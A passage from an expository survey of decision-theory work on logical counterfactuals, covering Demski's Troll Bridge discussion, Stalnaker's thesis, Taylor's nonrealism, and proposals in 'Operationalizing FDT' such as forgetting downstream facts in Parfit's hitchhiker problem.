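The reader also doubted that learning could help, because if we can't say which step of the troll's argument is wrong, a system that learns to reason as we do should learn to accept the argument. Demski has a candidate for the wrong step, the inference from a proof that crossing is bad to the conclusion that the agent won't cross. But he hasn't described a system that learns to reject that inference and still reasons well elsewhere.

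Demski hoped that a strong enough guarantee about learning would rule out many such paradoxes at once. The reader replied that any method looks optimal by its own initial beliefs. Demski's counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers all computable hypotheses. It never does much worse than any computable predictor, and this guarantee doesn't rest only on its own initial beliefs. Nobody has proved a comparable result for restrictive counterfactual decision theory.

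### Can a conditional probability be the probability of a sentence?

C(A|B) is a sentence, so it has a probability of its own. Demski wanted this to equal the probability that A would be true if B were. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed something similar for ordinary "if" sentences. According to Stalnaker's thesis, there is a kind of conditional, written B → A, such that P(B → A) = P(A | B).

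As Demski explains, the thesis has an absurd consequence. The probability of the conditional is an average over whether B is true:

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) · P(B) + P(A → B | not B) · P(not B)

Suppose that the thesis still holds after one learns whether B is true. Then P(A → B | B) equals P(B | A and B), which is 1, and P(A → B | not B) equals P(B | A and not B), which is 0. Therefore

P(B | A) = P(A → B) = 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(not B) = P(B)

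and nothing is ever evidence for anything else. In Newcomb's problem, a full box would be no more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Demski regards Stalnaker's thesis as dead and says that his own version for counterfactuals is "possibly deranged, too".

The calculation requires the equality to hold exactly, even after the agent learns the outcome. Demski wants the two expectations to agree approximately when the agent chooses, so the calculation doesn't directly refute the restrictive theory. But it means that the agreement can't be a general law about sentences of the form C(A|B), and would have to result from what the agent has learned about its decisions.

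A reader suggested treating counterfactual probability as basic and dropping the sentence. Demski was open to this and thought the main drawback would be that one counterfactual could no longer appear inside another.

### No fact of the matter

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor considers a more radical view called counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. While choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider sentences of the form "if I take this action, that result follows". These are ordinary logical conditionals, which are false only if the agent takes the action and the result doesn't follow. Once the agent has worked out that it won't take an action, every such conditional about that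 action is true, so these conditionals no longer help it choose.

On this view, an agent has alternatives only because it hasn't finished computing, which is also why it can condition on its own output. Taylor identifies two problems. First, an observer with more computing power may already know what the agent will do and so see no alternatives, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Second, an agent that becomes sure of its action too soon can accept any conditional about the other actions, like the agent that settles for $5.

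In the discussion, Demski suggested that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of logical conditionals. Conditional probabilities would still fail at Troll Bridge unless the nonrealist treated them as basic and gave up the ratio formula. Demski was also surprised that Taylor's nonrealism seemed to combine the subjective and inferential theories, because he thinks the two theories start from very different intuitions.

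Taylor herself had come to prefer another approach, in which an agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, turns left, and later wonders what would have happened if it had turned right. Code A always turns left in that situation, so a robot that turned right would have had different code, B, and would have read B instead. This approach avoids supposing anything logically impossible, but it requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

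Demski objected that these alternative pasts could mislead the robot. Suppose it has learned from many trials that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. A robot that turns right anyway might have come from a very different world, perhaps one where turning right usually yields 100. The actual robot might then turn right because its imagined counterpart gets such a high reward. Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion and expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

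### Cutting and forgetting

*Operationalizing FDT*, published in March 2026, proposes changing what the agent knows before it conditions on an action. It uses a graph whose arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. Its main example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if she predicts that they will pay her once there. Being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

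Once in town, an agent that conditions on everything it knows gets 999 if it pays and 1,000 if it refuses, so it refuses. A reliable driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. In the graph, an arrow leads from "my program pays" to "I am in town", so the agent has observed something downstream of its decision. This can't happen with physical causation, because the effects of a choice come after it.

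The agent therefore has two separate choices to make before it conditions on its action. It can cut the arrows that lead into the action or leave them in place, and it can keep or forget what it knows about downstream facts. The table gives the results for an agent in town that has not already committed to paying.

| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the action | Refuses | Pays |
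| Leave the arrows in place | Refuses (this is plain EDT) | Pays (EDT with forgetting) |

Forgetting is enough to make the agent pay, whether or not the agent also cuts the arrows. The essay's best guess is that the agent should both forget and cut the arrows, but it describes the choice between the two forgetting rules as unclear. EDT with forgetting burns the $10 in logical XOR blackmail, and it also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents merely because they reason similarly.

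Forgetting can make the two expectations differ, though Demski wants them to agree. If the driver is almost infallible, an agent in town expects 1,000 conditional on refusing, provided it gives refusing some probability. After it forgets that it is in town, that expectation falls to almost nothing. An agent that bet by the expectation it had before forgetting and chose by the one it had after would lose money to the bookmaker. The essay's proposal avoids this gap because its agent never updates on observations, so it would bet and choose from the same beliefs.

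The essay adopts that rule for a different reason, which is that EDT and the self-indication assumption together count some evidence twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose the coin is fair, tails means two wakings, and each waking brings the offer of a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. The self-indication assumption gives tails a probability of 2/3. An agent that follows EDT also reasons that if it accepts now, it accepts at both wakings, so tails is worth $2. It calculates

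(2/3) · 2 − (1/3) · 3 = 1/3

and accepts. But over many tosses the bet brings (1/2) · 2 − (1/2) · 3 = −0.50 on average. If the agent leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, it declines. The essay expects functional decision theory to have the same problem, since it also lets one decision take credit for what several copies do.

### What makes one logical fact cause another?

All this depends on knowing which logical facts lie downstream of others. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes inferring this from conditional independence, as statisticians do with physical causes. If two facts are correlated but become independent once a third is known, only some arrangements of arrows among the three are possible. The agent's probabilities for logical sentences could supply the correlations. But a sentence the agent has already proved has probability 1 and is independent of everything, so the agent would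 have to recover an earlier state of uncertainty, as in logical XOR blackmail.

Another definition avoids the need to forget. In information theory, two strings X and Y share information if

K(X) + K(Y) > K(X, Y)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the string or strings. By analogy, two logical facts are related if the shortest argument for both is shorter than the two separate arguments put together. This works for facts the agent already knows. A reader pointed out that it seems to detect only positive relationships. One fact can make another less probable, but having a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove.

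Independence doesn't always determine the direction of an arrow either. If all we know is that two facts are correlated, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. The essay expresses the hope that other facts will usually settle the direction in a rich enough network. For now, its procedure is to guess the graph intuitively, then revise it until it fits the independence rules. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises decision theorists generally for treating causal diagrams as heuristic devices instead of formal mathematical objects, and the criticism applies to this initial guess.

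Other work avoids logical causation. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that updateless agents should use conditional probability instead. It compares realistic agents whose programs are similar but not identical, and concludes that those that condition cooperate reliably while those that use logical counterfactuals do not. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets logical counterfactuals aside and doesn't try to define in the abstract when two algorithms are the same. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditional expectations over causal interventions for their self-predicting agents partly because this makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

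None of these approaches supplies the constraints Demski was looking for. Readers of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics. One of them outlined a theory under which an agent would cross Troll Bridge and its counterfactual and conditional expectations would agree, if the agent explores and exploratory actions turn out like deliberate ones. The theory did not explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals.
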